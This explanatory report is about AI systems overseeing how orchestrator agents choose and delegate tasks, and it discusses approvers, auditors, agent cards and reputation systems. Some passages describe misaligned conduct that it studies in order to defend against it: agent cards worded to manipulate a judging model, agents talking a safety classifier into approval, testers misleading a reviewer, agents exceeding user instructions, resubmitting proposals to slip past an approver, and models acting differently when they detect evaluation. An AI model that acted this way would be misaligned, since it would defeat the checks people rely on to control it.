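# AI oversight of how AI agents are chosen and assigned tasks

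## How AI systems choose other agents, and the case for a second AI to check the choice

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Some companies now assign several agents to one job, and in some of these systems an agent, rather than a programmer or a manager, decides which other agent does each part. This delegation, like delegation in an office, requires someone to split the work, choose who does each part, grant access and a budget, and step in when things go badly. Researchers have recently begun to propose that a second AI system should check these decisions. Much of their work consists of designs and arguments rather than experiments.

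An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents. A router has a smaller job, deciding which model or agent should handle a single request, usually by weighing quality against cost. A candidate agent is any agent that could receive a task, and the assigned agent is the one that does. An assignment decision is the choice of an agent for a task, together with the permissions, budget and limits that go with it. An assigned agent may pass part of its task to another agent, which may do the same, forming a delegation chain. An overseer is an AI system, separate from the orchestrator, that advises on, approves or audits assignment decisions.

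Routers and orchestrators are used in different kinds of systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It describes customer-facing systems in which a router passes a query, with its full context, to one specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. It describes orchestrators mainly in commercial coding tools, where they start worker agents to handle parts of a programming job in parallel. The report calls deliberate coordination among agents outside coding "rare" as of mid-2026.

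Survey figures look somewhat higher. In a Deloitte survey of 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026, 15% reported scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments, 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing small numbers of them, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). These shares add up to 100%, so the sample apparently includes no firms without agents, and the share of all US companies with such deployments is presumably below 15%. Respondents may also define "orchestrated" more loosely than Reid and colleagues do.

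### Five steps in one assignment

Suppose a company's orchestrator must reconcile 10,000 supplier invoices by matching each one against the order and the delivery record, then pay the undisputed ones.

The orchestrator begins by dividing the task. It could give the matching and the paying to different agents, or give both to one. Organisations have long separated such duties so that nobody both initiates and approves a payment, and Reid and colleagues count this among the human practices that companies can extend to agents. If the orchestrator gives both jobs to one agent, that agent will decide which invoices are undisputed and also release the money.

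Next it finds three candidates. One is a cheap general-purpose agent. Another is a specialist in supplier payments that costs more and has a good record. The third, which belongs to an outside firm the company has never dealt with, has the self-description that best fits the job. The orchestrator compares them and picks the outside agent.

It then grants permissions and a budget. Here these include access to the ledger and the suppliers' bank details, authority to pay up to a set limit, an allowance for computing costs, and a rule on whether the agent may pass work to others. This step largely determines how much damage a poor choice can do. A mediocre agent that can only propose payments is a nuisance, but if it can also make them, it could empty an account.

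The remaining step is reassignment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists several reasons for an orchestrator to reconsider its choice partway through a task: the assigned agent slows down, exceeds its budget, delivers an intermediate result that fails a check, or stops responding. Switching agents can also introduce errors. If the outside agent stalls after 5,000 invoices, its replacement needs an exact record of which suppliers have already been paid, or it will pay some of them twice.

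### From the Contract Net to agent cards

Computer scientists automated this kind of decision long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can share work by negotiation, and demonstrates the method in a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A node (one computer in the network) that has a task acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. In Smith's example, the manager needs signal data from one area, so only nodes with a sensor in that area may bid.

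Nodes rank the announcements they receive, and an idle node bids on the one that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the top bidder, which becomes the contractor. Both sides therefore choose: in the simulation, managers select for good coverage of their area, while sensor nodes select the nearest manager. A contractor may split its task and become the manager of further contractors, forming a delegation chain. If the manager terminates a contract, every subcontract under it ends too. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

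Smith's message types already cover most of the five steps. There are types for announcing, bidding, awarding, reporting and terminating, but none for granting permissions or a spending limit. Smith also let bidders describe themselves, which did no harm in the simulation. Each bid listed a position and some sensors in a shared vocabulary, and the nodes had nothing to gain by overstating their equipment because they belonged to one system with one purpose.

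When an orchestrator searches for agents on the internet, strangers may own the candidates, and a language model has to interpret the prose descriptions. One protocol for this is Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could pass tasks to one another. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that more than 150 organisations support it. The protocol starts with the agent card, a machine-readable file in which an agent describes its identity, skills and endpoint (the network address where it accepts work) to possible clients.

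The sequence runs as follows.

1. The orchestrator obtains the addresses of possible providers from the user, from a registry or from its own configuration.
2. It fetches each provider's agent card, normally from a fixed location on the provider's domain.
3. It places the card's free-text fields into the input of its language model. These include the agent's name, a description, and a list of skills with sample requests.
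4. The model judges from this text whether the agent suits the task, and the orchestrator settles on one.
5. The orchestrator goes down the card's list of connection methods, takes the first one it supports, and sends a message containing the task.
6. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task with an identifying number. The orchestrator follows that task through states such as "submitted", "working" and "input required" until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

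*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that an orchestrator can go from fetching an agent's card to choosing the agent "without human review". It also has little evidence to base the choice on, because the designers of Agent2Agent treat the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory, underlying model or plan. The information the client can see is largely advertising. Ghumare advises developers that the sample requests on a card are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a routing agent reads the skills list when it decides where to send work.

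A provider may sign its card cryptographically, which lets a client verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. But a correctly signed card can still contain false claims, and a dishonest provider can word the card to sway the model that reads it. Cards also differ from the bids in Smith's scheme, which responded to a particular announcement, because a provider writes its card as a general advertisement before anyone has the task in mind. An orchestrator that chooses from cards alone therefore hasn't asked any candidate about these 10,000 invoices.

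The protocol also does not supply a record of which other agents the orchestrator considered or why it passed them over. Ghumare lists only four objects that Agent2Agent standardises: the card, the task, the messages, and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

Public use of the cards is still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 cards. A scan of public domains would miss agents on private company networks, so this figure is a poor measure of how many agents delegate to one another. It does suggest that the open market of agents that don't know one another, where the invoice company found its third candidate, mostly doesn't exist yet.

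### Why the finished work can hide a bad choice

Suppose the outside agent reports back within the hour. It has paid 9,400 invoices and set 600 aside as disputed, and the total matches the bank statement. Someone in the finance department checks 50 random payments against the orders and finds nothing wrong. This evidence suggests that the orchestrator chose well.

The sample is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the outside agent wrongly pays one invoice in 200, which comes to 47 bad payments, and the specialist would have wrongly paid one in 2,000, or about five. The probability that a random sample of 50 payments contains no mistakes is 0.995⁵⁰, about 78%, for the outside agent and 0.9995⁵⁰, about 98%, for the specialist. A clean sample is likely in both cases, so it barely helps to tell the two agents apart, even though one makes ten times as many errors. Checking 500 payments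 would find at least one of the outside agent's mistakes about 92% of the time, but only after the money had gone out.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises a mistake on sight, but some mistakes show up only when records are compared. If a supplier bills twice for the same delivery under two invoice numbers, each payment has an order and a delivery record behind it, and only someone who compares the two payments will notice the duplicate.

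Other harm leaves no trace in the payments. The outside agent received the suppliers' names, prices and bank details to do the job. Its operator could have copied them, or the agent could have passed half the invoices to a subcontractor the company has never heard of, and the reconciled ledger would look the same. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues include in their threat model the case where an orchestrator discloses task context as it invokes an agent, before the agent has produced anything to check. An agent could therefore do harm by taking the data, even if it returned only an error message.

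Even if the outside agent was honest and competent, all 9,400 payments were right and nobody copied anything, the decision was a poor one. The orchestrator gave payment authority over thousands of invoices to an agent with no record, based on that agent's description of itself, when an agent with a good record was available. The quality of an assignment depends on what the orchestrator knew, or could easily have found out, when it decided. A good outcome may be luck, so it is weak evidence that the assignment was sound. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the assignment was poor, because a well-chosen specialist will sometimes make mistakes.

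### The argument for an AI overseer

A person reviewing the three candidates would probably have stopped this assignment, or at least asked a question. The case for having a second AI system do that review depends on four premises.

1. AI systems make assignment decisions in such numbers, and at such speed, that people cannot review them.
2. A bad assignment can do harm that a check of the output misses.
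3. Reviewing a proposed assignment is easier than making one.
4. The reviewer's errors differ enough from the orchestrator's for the reviewer to catch a useful share of them.

The case for having a machine review assignments depends on people being unable to review them all. Reid and colleagues argue that they cannot, because agents operate at machine speed, failures can spread through a system before a person intervenes, and escalation procedures built around a human pace become overloaded. Tomašev and colleagues argue that human experts become a bottleneck because following long reasoning traces and switching between contexts makes them worse at spotting errors. Delegation chains add to the load, since every link involves its own assignment decision.

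The premise about hidden harm is a reason to check orchestrators' choices, even though letting them choose freely and checking only the results would take fewer resources. That would miss the harm in the invoice case, where data can leave the company as soon as the outside agent starts work. Only a check before the permissions take effect could prevent this, but a later audit of the choice could still find the unwarranted trust and perhaps stop the next assignment of the same kind.

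The overseer would be practical because reviewing a choice takes less work than making one. The orchestrator had to work out how to split the job, search for agents, compare three dissimilar candidates and set the terms. An overseer starts from a finished proposal and can check narrow questions about it, such as whether the agent has ever handled payments for the company, and whether it needs authority to release money or only to prepare a payment list. A bad answer to either question would be enough to hold up the assignment, and the overseer would not have to know which of the other two agents was better.

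The case for a second AI depends on its errors differing from the orchestrator's, because an overseer that repeats the orchestrator's mistakes adds cost but little benefit. Two systems have correlated errors when they tend to go wrong on the same cases. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen among agents that share a specification, because one flaw can recur identically in every copy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures are more likely to coincide when there is too little variety among the agents that receive work.

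An overseer helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the orchestrator. Suppose an orchestrator makes a bad assignment 5% of the time, and an overseer misses 20% of bad assignments in general. If the overseer's errors are independent of the orchestrator's, it misses 20% of the 5%, and bad assignments fall to 1% of the total. If it misses all of the orchestrator's bad assignments, the rate stays at 5%. An overseer running on the same language model as the invoice company's orchestrator would read the same glowing agent card and might well rate it just as highly.

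## Advisor, approver, auditor: the roles an AI overseer can take

An advisor makes a recommendation before the orchestrator decides, an approver can block the decision before it takes effect, and an auditor examines it afterwards. Two overseers could both conclude that the outside agent is a poor choice for the invoice job, but only one of them might keep the suppliers' bank details inside the company. The result depends on when the overseer acts, what it can see and what it can stop.

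| Role | When it acts | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Before the orchestrator commits to an agent | The task, the candidates and the evidence so far | Nothing, because the orchestrator can ignore it |
| Approver | After the orchestrator has chosen, before the agent receives any permissions | The complete proposal: task, chosen agent, permissions, budget and limits | The proposed assignment |
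| Auditor | After the assignment has taken effect | The proposal, the work so far and other past assignments | Nothing that has already happened, though its findings can lead the company to revoke permissions |

The risk of shared errors is one reason to keep the overseer separate from the orchestrator in all three roles. Another is that a model that is the only judge of its own work has an incentive to rationalise what it has already done, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

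### The invoice job under each role

Suppose the company adds an advisor. The orchestrator describes the job and its three candidates. The advisor recommends the specialist, and suggests allowing it only to prepare a payment list that another agent will check and release. Because nothing has been decided yet, the advisor can also question how the orchestrator has split the job. But the orchestrator can still choose the outside agent against this advice.

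Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers an advisor that works this way, although it helps with tasks in general, not specifically with assigning them. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a cheaper model that does the work and consults a stronger one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve. The stronger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never uses tools. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the stronger model reads the full conversation, so it doesn't depend on the working model for a fair summary of the problem.

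However, the advisor can review an assignment only when the working model consults it. An orchestrator that wrongly treats the outside agent as an obvious choice would have no reason to do so, so the advisor will tend to miss confident mistakes. A company could avoid this by requiring a consultation for every assignment that involves money or private data.

An approver would receive the finished proposal to use the outside agent, give it access to the ledger and bank details, and authorize it to pay up to the limit. It could refuse because the company has no record of this agent, and the bank details would not be shared. This only works if the orchestrator can't grant the permissions alone. If the orchestrator holds the credentials and can pass them on directly, the "approver" is an advisor that the orchestrator has instructions to obey.

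*Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a formal system for authorising what agents may do, includes a "group delegation" rule that would prevent this. Under the rule, a delegation is valid only if several parties authorise it, for example *n* out of *m*. If the orchestrator and one overseer must both authorise every assignment, the overseer is an approver in the strict sense.

The choice of *n* determines whether adding an overseer catches more bad assignments or fewer. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of bad assignments, and the company adds a second one whose errors are independent of the first's. If the orchestrator and both overseers must all agree, a bad assignment gets through only when both overseers miss it, which happens 4% of the time. If any two of the three are enough, the orchestrator's own vote counts as one, so a bad assignment gets through when at least one overseer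 misses it. That happens 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the time, compared with 20% for a single overseer.

An auditor would review the assignment later, perhaps the next day, when the outside agent might already have copied the bank details. By then it has evidence that nobody had when the task was assigned, such as the payments themselves, complaints from suppliers and any logs that reveal subcontractors. It can also compare many decisions at once. Suppose it reviews 200 assignments and finds that the orchestrator gave 150 of them to the candidate with the most impressive agent card, often when another candidate had a better record. An approver that saw these one at a time might have passed most of them, because each looked defensible. If the audit begins while the agent is still working, the company can revoke the agent's access and limit the damage.

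The technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) uses different categories for what it calls "guardian agents". Reviewers check AI-generated content, monitors track agents' actions for follow-up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. A protector could serve as an approver, but the categories concern what agents do and produce, not specifically how they are chosen. In February 2026 Gartner described deployments of guardian agents as "mainly prototypes or pilots", according to *5 learnings from first ever gartner* (2026), an article a security vendor contributed to The Hacker News.

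### Approvers already in use

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier acts as both approver and auditor when an agent delegates work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier, itself a language model, which evaluates an agent's riskier actions before they run. One such action is starting a subagent, another agent that takes on part of the job. The classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it out and can deny the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

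The early check is necessary because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session, so any task looks as if the user had requested it. Suppose a user asks for a tidy-up of old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the main agent tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server. A checker that watched only the subagent would see an agent following an instruction to delete. At the handoff, the classifier can still compare that instruction with what the user wrote.

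Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In its tests, restoring both made the classifier worse at judging cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions.

This suggests that an approver of assignments should examine the proposal and ignore the orchestrator's argument for it. That is hard to arrange, because the approver needs information about the candidates, and the candidates or their owners wrote much of what is available. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a verifier can itself be attacked, and an agent card is an easy way to attack one.

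The full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic gives no separate error rate for handoffs. The classifier checks whether the user authorised the task but doesn't compare the subagent with other candidates, which is a narrower job than reviewing an assignment decision. This limited form of approval is probably now common, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would use it from 14 August 2026.

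OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a similar reviewer for actions that would cross the limits of the agent's protected workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent does this job because the main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. An orchestrator whose goal is to get 10,000 invoices paid would be under the same pressure.

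The OpenAI reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it received in internal use. This could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was lenient, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on synthetic cases in which an agent had overreached. It correctly denied 90.3% of them. They also report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

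*SentinelAgent* (2026), a research system for delegation chains in US federal agencies, comes closer to reviewing the delegation itself. Each time an agent passes work on, the system checks whether the new task still fits the original intent. It then restricts which actions the agent can take and validates the output. Together, the three stages caught every attack in a benchmark of 516 scenarios, with no false alarms.

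Most of these checks follow fixed rules, but the check on intent requires a language model to judge whether one statement follows from another. The model initially detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After further training on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3%, though the paper still treats intent as its main open problem. The intent check matters most for the choice of agent because a rule can establish that the outside agent has permission to read the ledger, but deciding whether giving it the ledger serves the company's purpose requires judgment.

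### When the roles overlap

If an orchestrator follows its advisor's recommendation in 1,000 assignments out of 1,000, it may be accepting the advice by default, or it may have weighed every recommendation and found it sound. If it accepts by default, the orchestrator still formally decides, but the advisor's mistakes become bad assignments, and the company has only moved the unreviewed decision from one AI system to another. The company could test for this by inserting some deliberately bad advice, such as a recommendation to use an agent that lacks the necessary skills, and counting how often the orchestrator objects.

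Tomašev and colleagues give a reason to expect too much deference. They borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop junior crew from voicing concerns. They suggest that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because it tends to flatter and follow instructions. They are describing an agent that receives a task, but an orchestrator that receives advice could behave the same way. Anthropic's advisor is deliberately the more capable model, which creates such a gap. Deferring to it may well improve decisions, but a company that relies on that deference should treat the advisor as the decision-maker and review its choices accordingly.

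An approver can also become a second orchestrator if it refuses the outside agent and names the specialist instead. Doing this well requires comparing candidates and setting terms, so the approver loses the advantage of having an easier job than the orchestrator. If the replacement takes effect at once, nobody reviews the specialist's assignment. One remedy is to treat the replacement as a new proposal that a different overseer must approve. Letting the approver narrow the proposal instead, for example by lowering the payment limit, is safer because the agent then receives less authority than the orchestrator requested.

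Codex avoids the problem by having the main agent, not the reviewer, look for alternatives. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer returns a decision with its reasons, and after a refusal the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

An approver that can only refuse can still end up choosing the agent, because refusing two of three candidates in effect picks the third. Retries also make it easier to get a bad assignment approved. If an approver misses 20% of bad assignments and judges each attempt independently, an orchestrator that submits five slightly different versions of a bad proposal has a 67% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.8⁵). The true figure should be lower, since a real approver would probably give similar verdicts on similar proposals, but the risk is still a good reason to limit retries. A limit of three attempts reduces the chance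 in this example to 49%. Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after three denials in a row, or 20 in total.

An auditor acts too late to stop the assignment it examines, but its findings can block later ones. Suppose it discovers that the outside agent paid some suppliers twice, and the company's software automatically removes that agent from the list of candidates. The auditor then has an approver's power over future assignments. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar framework, in which an error discovered after a task has closed lowers the agent's reputation, and a sudden fall in reputation cancels its active permissions.

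The power to ban an agent is cruder than an approver's power, because a ban applies to tasks that the auditor has never seen. An agent that pays suppliers twice may be good at translating their letters. A banned agent also gets no work, so it can't produce new evidence that the ban was a mistake. If the auditor was wrong about the double payments, the agent may stay excluded indefinitely. It would usually be better to give the auditor's findings to the orchestrator and the approver as evidence for their next decision, and to reserve automatic bans for serious cases such as theft.

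### Where third parties enter the DeepMind framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is one of the most complete designs for how agents should hand work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues organise it around five requirements.

1. Dynamic assessment: whoever hands out a task should know a candidate's current state, including its workload, its available computing power and the agents it already relies on. A reputation score alone is not enough.
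2. Adaptive execution: whoever hands out a task should be able to reassign it partway through.
3. Structural transparency: records of the process and the outcome should make it possible to attribute a failure, and to tell incompetence from malice.
4. Scalable market coordination: agents should find work through decentralised markets in which they bid for tasks, because the framework's designers doubt that central registries can grow large enough.
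5. Systemic resilience: agents should have strict roles and limited permissions, with enough variety among them that one flaw doesn't bring down many at once.

Before sending the outside agent any invoices, an orchestrator that met the first requirement would have asked which subcontractors the agent was using. The framework also relies on third parties at several points.

The external verifier comes closest to an approver. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a permission and use it competently without knowing enough to judge whether another agent should have it. Before such an agent passes on part of its task, it may need a third party to check the proposal and approve the transfer of permissions. Suppose the payments specialist wants a translation agent to read some disputed invoices in Portuguese, and proposes to share its access to the ledger. The verifier could point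 out that the translator needs only the text of those invoices.

This safeguard has the same weakness as an advisor that waits for questions, because an agent that overrates its own judgement may not consult the verifier. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. Before an agent gains access there, they would require approval from a person or a third party, where appropriate. They don't say who appoints the external verifier or what evidence it should use.

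The other third parties are mainly concerned with the work. Before the job starts, the two sides agree how often the assigned agent will report and who will inspect its progress, possibly a third-party monitoring contractor. At the end, if the client lacks the expertise or access to judge the result, it can turn to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel. Unlike an auditor of assignments, this auditing agent checks whether the assigned agent completed the task, not whether the orchestrator should have chosen it.

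Panels also settle disputes. The assigned agent puts down a deposit before it begins, and the system treats the task as successful unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and puts down a matching deposit. If an automatic procedure can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides what happens to the money. Errors that emerge slowly can miss the deadline. If the invoice company discovers a double payment after the period has ended, the agent's reputation suffers but it keeps its deposit.

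A company could therefore adopt the monitoring, the final audit and the panels and still let its orchestrator choose agents without review. It is also unknown how well any of this would work, because *Intelligent AI Delegation* presents a framework without experiments. It does not estimate how often an external verifier would stop a bad delegation or block a good one.

Some of the framework's ideas are specific enough for others to implement in software. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that make payments, maps the framework's requirements to concrete mechanisms, including eight checks that follow fixed rules, a queue for human review and commitments that both parties sign. Fixed rules suit questions such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, but they are much less suited to judging whether an agent's description of itself is believable.

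### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) makes an older and more ambitious version of the argument for separate roles. It concerns AI systems powerful enough to plan a factory or develop a drug. Much of the earlier discussion of AI risk had imagined a unitary agent, a single system that forms its own plans and acts on them. People may be unable to see such an agent's plans from outside, and they may have only one chance to give it the right goals.

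In Drexler's proposal, some models draft several different plans in response to a request, and others criticise and compare them. People use those critiques to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitoring guides revisions.

Drexler argues, without experimental evidence, that this arrangement can tolerate faults that would be disastrous in a unitary agent. A bad plan does no harm if the critics expose it, and most plans are discarded anyway. The planner also has to describe its plan clearly enough for other systems to carry it out, which makes it harder to hide intentions, and people can reject a plan simply because its explanation is poor. If a bad plan does get through, the first small step may reveal the problem before much money is spent. In a unitary agent, the flaw that spoiled the plan would also affect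 the action and the report on how it went.

By this standard, the invoice company's orchestrator has too many jobs. It proposes a division of the work, compares the candidates, chooses one and grants it permissions. An advisor would serve as an independent critic, and an approver would prevent the orchestrator from making the choice alone. Drexler's description of language models as systems that are not agents is out of date, because companies have since built agents out of them. But his proposal concerns how to divide the roles, and it allows any kind of system to fill them.

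Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to Drexler's earlier idea of dividing AI into separate services. He argued that if none of the services has the general intelligence that hard tasks require, the arrangement is too weak to matter, and if one of them does, the whole problem of giving a powerful AI the right goals remains for that service. Soares thought that plans of this kind try to avoid the central problem instead of solving it.

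Drexler argues that separate roles need not be narrow. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an extremely capable model could fill any of the roles. This answers the objection that such a system would be weak, but Drexler accepts that some components may be powerful and have the wrong goals. To contain them, he relies on a claim from an earlier post that collusion among highly capable systems is fragile under conditions people could easily arrange.

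Working around this problem may be good enough for today's invoice orchestrator, because an overseer is useful if it catches a fair share of bad choices. The workaround would be much less reassuring if the orchestrator were capable enough to deceive every model that checked it.

A commenter on Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals adds much. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂*N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even a choice among four billion plans conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bytes. Nearly everything in the final plan therefore comes from whoever proposed it. An approver that answers only yes or no contributes even less, at most one bit per answer.

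One bit, a yes or no, can be enough to prevent a theft, so the argument applies more to an approver's power to improve assignments than to its power to stop bad ones. It is also a reason for approvers to explain their refusals. The reviewer in Codex explains its refusals, and Trębacz and colleagues report that in internal use the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of them.

Another objection in the comments is that a system can behave badly even if all its parts behave well. A corporation can do harm even if its employees are decent people, and the goals of large organisations can be very hard to change. One commenter expected trouble over budgets in particular, since any organisation is under strong internal pressure to obtain a larger one. Drexler's safeguards include a limited budget for each task, but this doesn't help if the limits keep rising.

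Suppose the orchestrator requests a 10% increase in the payment agent's limit every month, always giving a plausible reason such as more invoices or higher prices. The approver compares each request with the previous month's limit and approves it because the increase is modest. After two years the limit is nearly ten times the original (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), although no single decision looks unreasonable. An auditor that compared the current limit with the original would detect the change immediately.

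## Judging candidate agents before they receive a task

An approver that ignores the orchestrator's arguments still needs evidence about the candidates. This may include a candidate's description of itself, signed credentials, its reputation, and measurements of how well it has done similar work. For the outside agent in the invoice job, the company has only the agent's description of itself.

An overseer can use descriptions to rule out agents whose providers don't claim they can do the job, but descriptions don't show whether an agent can do any of what its provider claims.

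### What a signature proves

A provider's signature on its own card doesn't make the claims true, so a credential is more useful when someone else signs it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol, would give every agent an identity credential from a global registry, tying it to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. Before using an agent, a client would check that the credentials describing it come from a genuine issuer, that they belong to this agent, and that the permissions they list fall within the limits on its identity credential.

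With such a credential, the company would know whom to pursue if the outside agent copied the suppliers' bank details, but not whether the agent can match invoices. To show what an agent can do, Tomašev and colleagues propose credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, signed by a reputable consortium or other agents. A skill credential proves that the issuer vouched for the agent, but the company still wouldn't know how hard the issuer's test was or whether the agent is still the one that took it.

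Agents can change without notice because many of them rely on a model that another company hosts. In *BiasBusters*, a study of how language models choose tools, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that some of their results for a DeepSeek model varied strangely between runs. They traced this to a silent update that had put a different model at the same address. A credential an agent earned before such an update would still have a valid signature afterward.

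### Reputation is easy to inflate

Tomašev and colleagues describe an unalterable ledger that records every task an agent completes, including whether the task succeeded, what it cost and whether it met the deadline. They point out that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose the outside agent accepts only invoices with one order and one delivery, and gets 99% of them right. The specialist gets 99.5% of these simple invoices right and 90% of complicated ones, and handles equal numbers of both. The specialist's overall score is 94.75%, so it looks worse than the outside agent even though it is better at the only work they both do. A record that separates results by type of task, like the skill profiles some routers use, would show this.

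A ledger also depends on honest entries. The largest public test so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing agents on blockchains, which launched in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or leave feedback. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for reviewers whose behaviour suggested that one party controlled many accounts.

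| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The rules forbid an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but this is little protection if they can open more accounts. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because one reviewer may be rating how often an agent is online and another how often it succeeds. Few reviews are linked to a transaction that a third party could verify.

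The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work. These checks would be much closer to measured performance, but the registry had no confirmed deployment on the main networks during the study.

These results come from an open system where reviews cost almost nothing, so they don't show that all reputation is worthless. A company's own records of the agents it has used would avoid most of these problems, but some harm is never recorded. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a leak of private data can be hard to trace to one agent, so reputation would be slow to reflect it. The survey also warns that requiring a reputation favours incumbents. The outside agent may lack a record only because it is new.

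### How much trust one task requires

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public history, which is the same for every client. Trust involves a private threshold that a client sets for a particular task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short.

Thresholds differ because they depend on how much a client gains when the agent gets an item right (*B*) and loses when it gets one wrong (*L*). If the agent is right with probability *p*, using it is worthwhile only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L*/(*L* + *B*).

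If translating a supplier's letter saves $5 and a bad translation costs $20, an agent needs to be right more than 80% of the time (20/25) to be worth using. If paying an invoice automatically saves $2 and a wrong payment costs $398 on average, the threshold is 99.5% (398/400). An agent that is right 99% of the time should translate the letters but not make the payments.

The threshold also depends on the permissions that come with the task. If the agent only prepares a payment list, and another agent checks it before any money moves, a mistake might cost $18 instead of $398. The threshold then falls to 90%, and the same agent qualifies. An overseer that doubts a candidate can therefore propose narrower permissions instead of refusing it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents that have earned little trust.

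*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong that includes stake and constraint as categories of trust, alongside claims, proof and reputation. A client learns little about an agent's competence from a stake such as a deposit or a constraint such as a spending cap, but either one reduces what the client loses if the agent fails.

### Testing a candidate on known work

The most direct evidence comes from a trial. The invoice company could take invoices it settled last year, replace the names and bank details with invented ones, add some duplicate bills, and compare the agent's decisions with the correct ones. This would show how often the agent makes mistakes, including those that a random sample of finished payments would miss, and no real data would leave the company.

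Such a trial has to be large. To be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 200, the threshold given above for payments, the company would need about 600 trial invoices without an error (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). To establish an error rate below one in 2,000, it would need about 6,000. That might be reasonable before an agent handles payments every month, but excessive for one afternoon's work.

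An agent that does well in a trial may still behave differently later. The real invoices may be harder than last year's, or the provider may switch to a cheaper model. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated and some tailored their behaviour to evaluations. An agent could therefore do well in a trial partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

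### SECCARD: screening the cards

Trials and track records are often unavailable for an unfamiliar agent, so an orchestrator may have to start from the agent card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, which looks for signs of manipulation in a card before the card can influence the orchestrator's choice. They group manipulations into three broad classes: attempts to influence which agent the orchestrator selects, misrepresentation of what the agent can do, and attempts to evade detection.

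SECCARD has three layers.

1. A structural check confirms that the card follows the Agent2Agent format and contains all eight required fields.
2. A set of fixed rules looks for suspicious features in the text, web addresses and skills, and adds up a severity score. A score below 3 counts as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious, and 8 or more as malicious.
3. A language model, called the judge, reads the parts of the card that an orchestrator would use and gives one of the same three verdicts.

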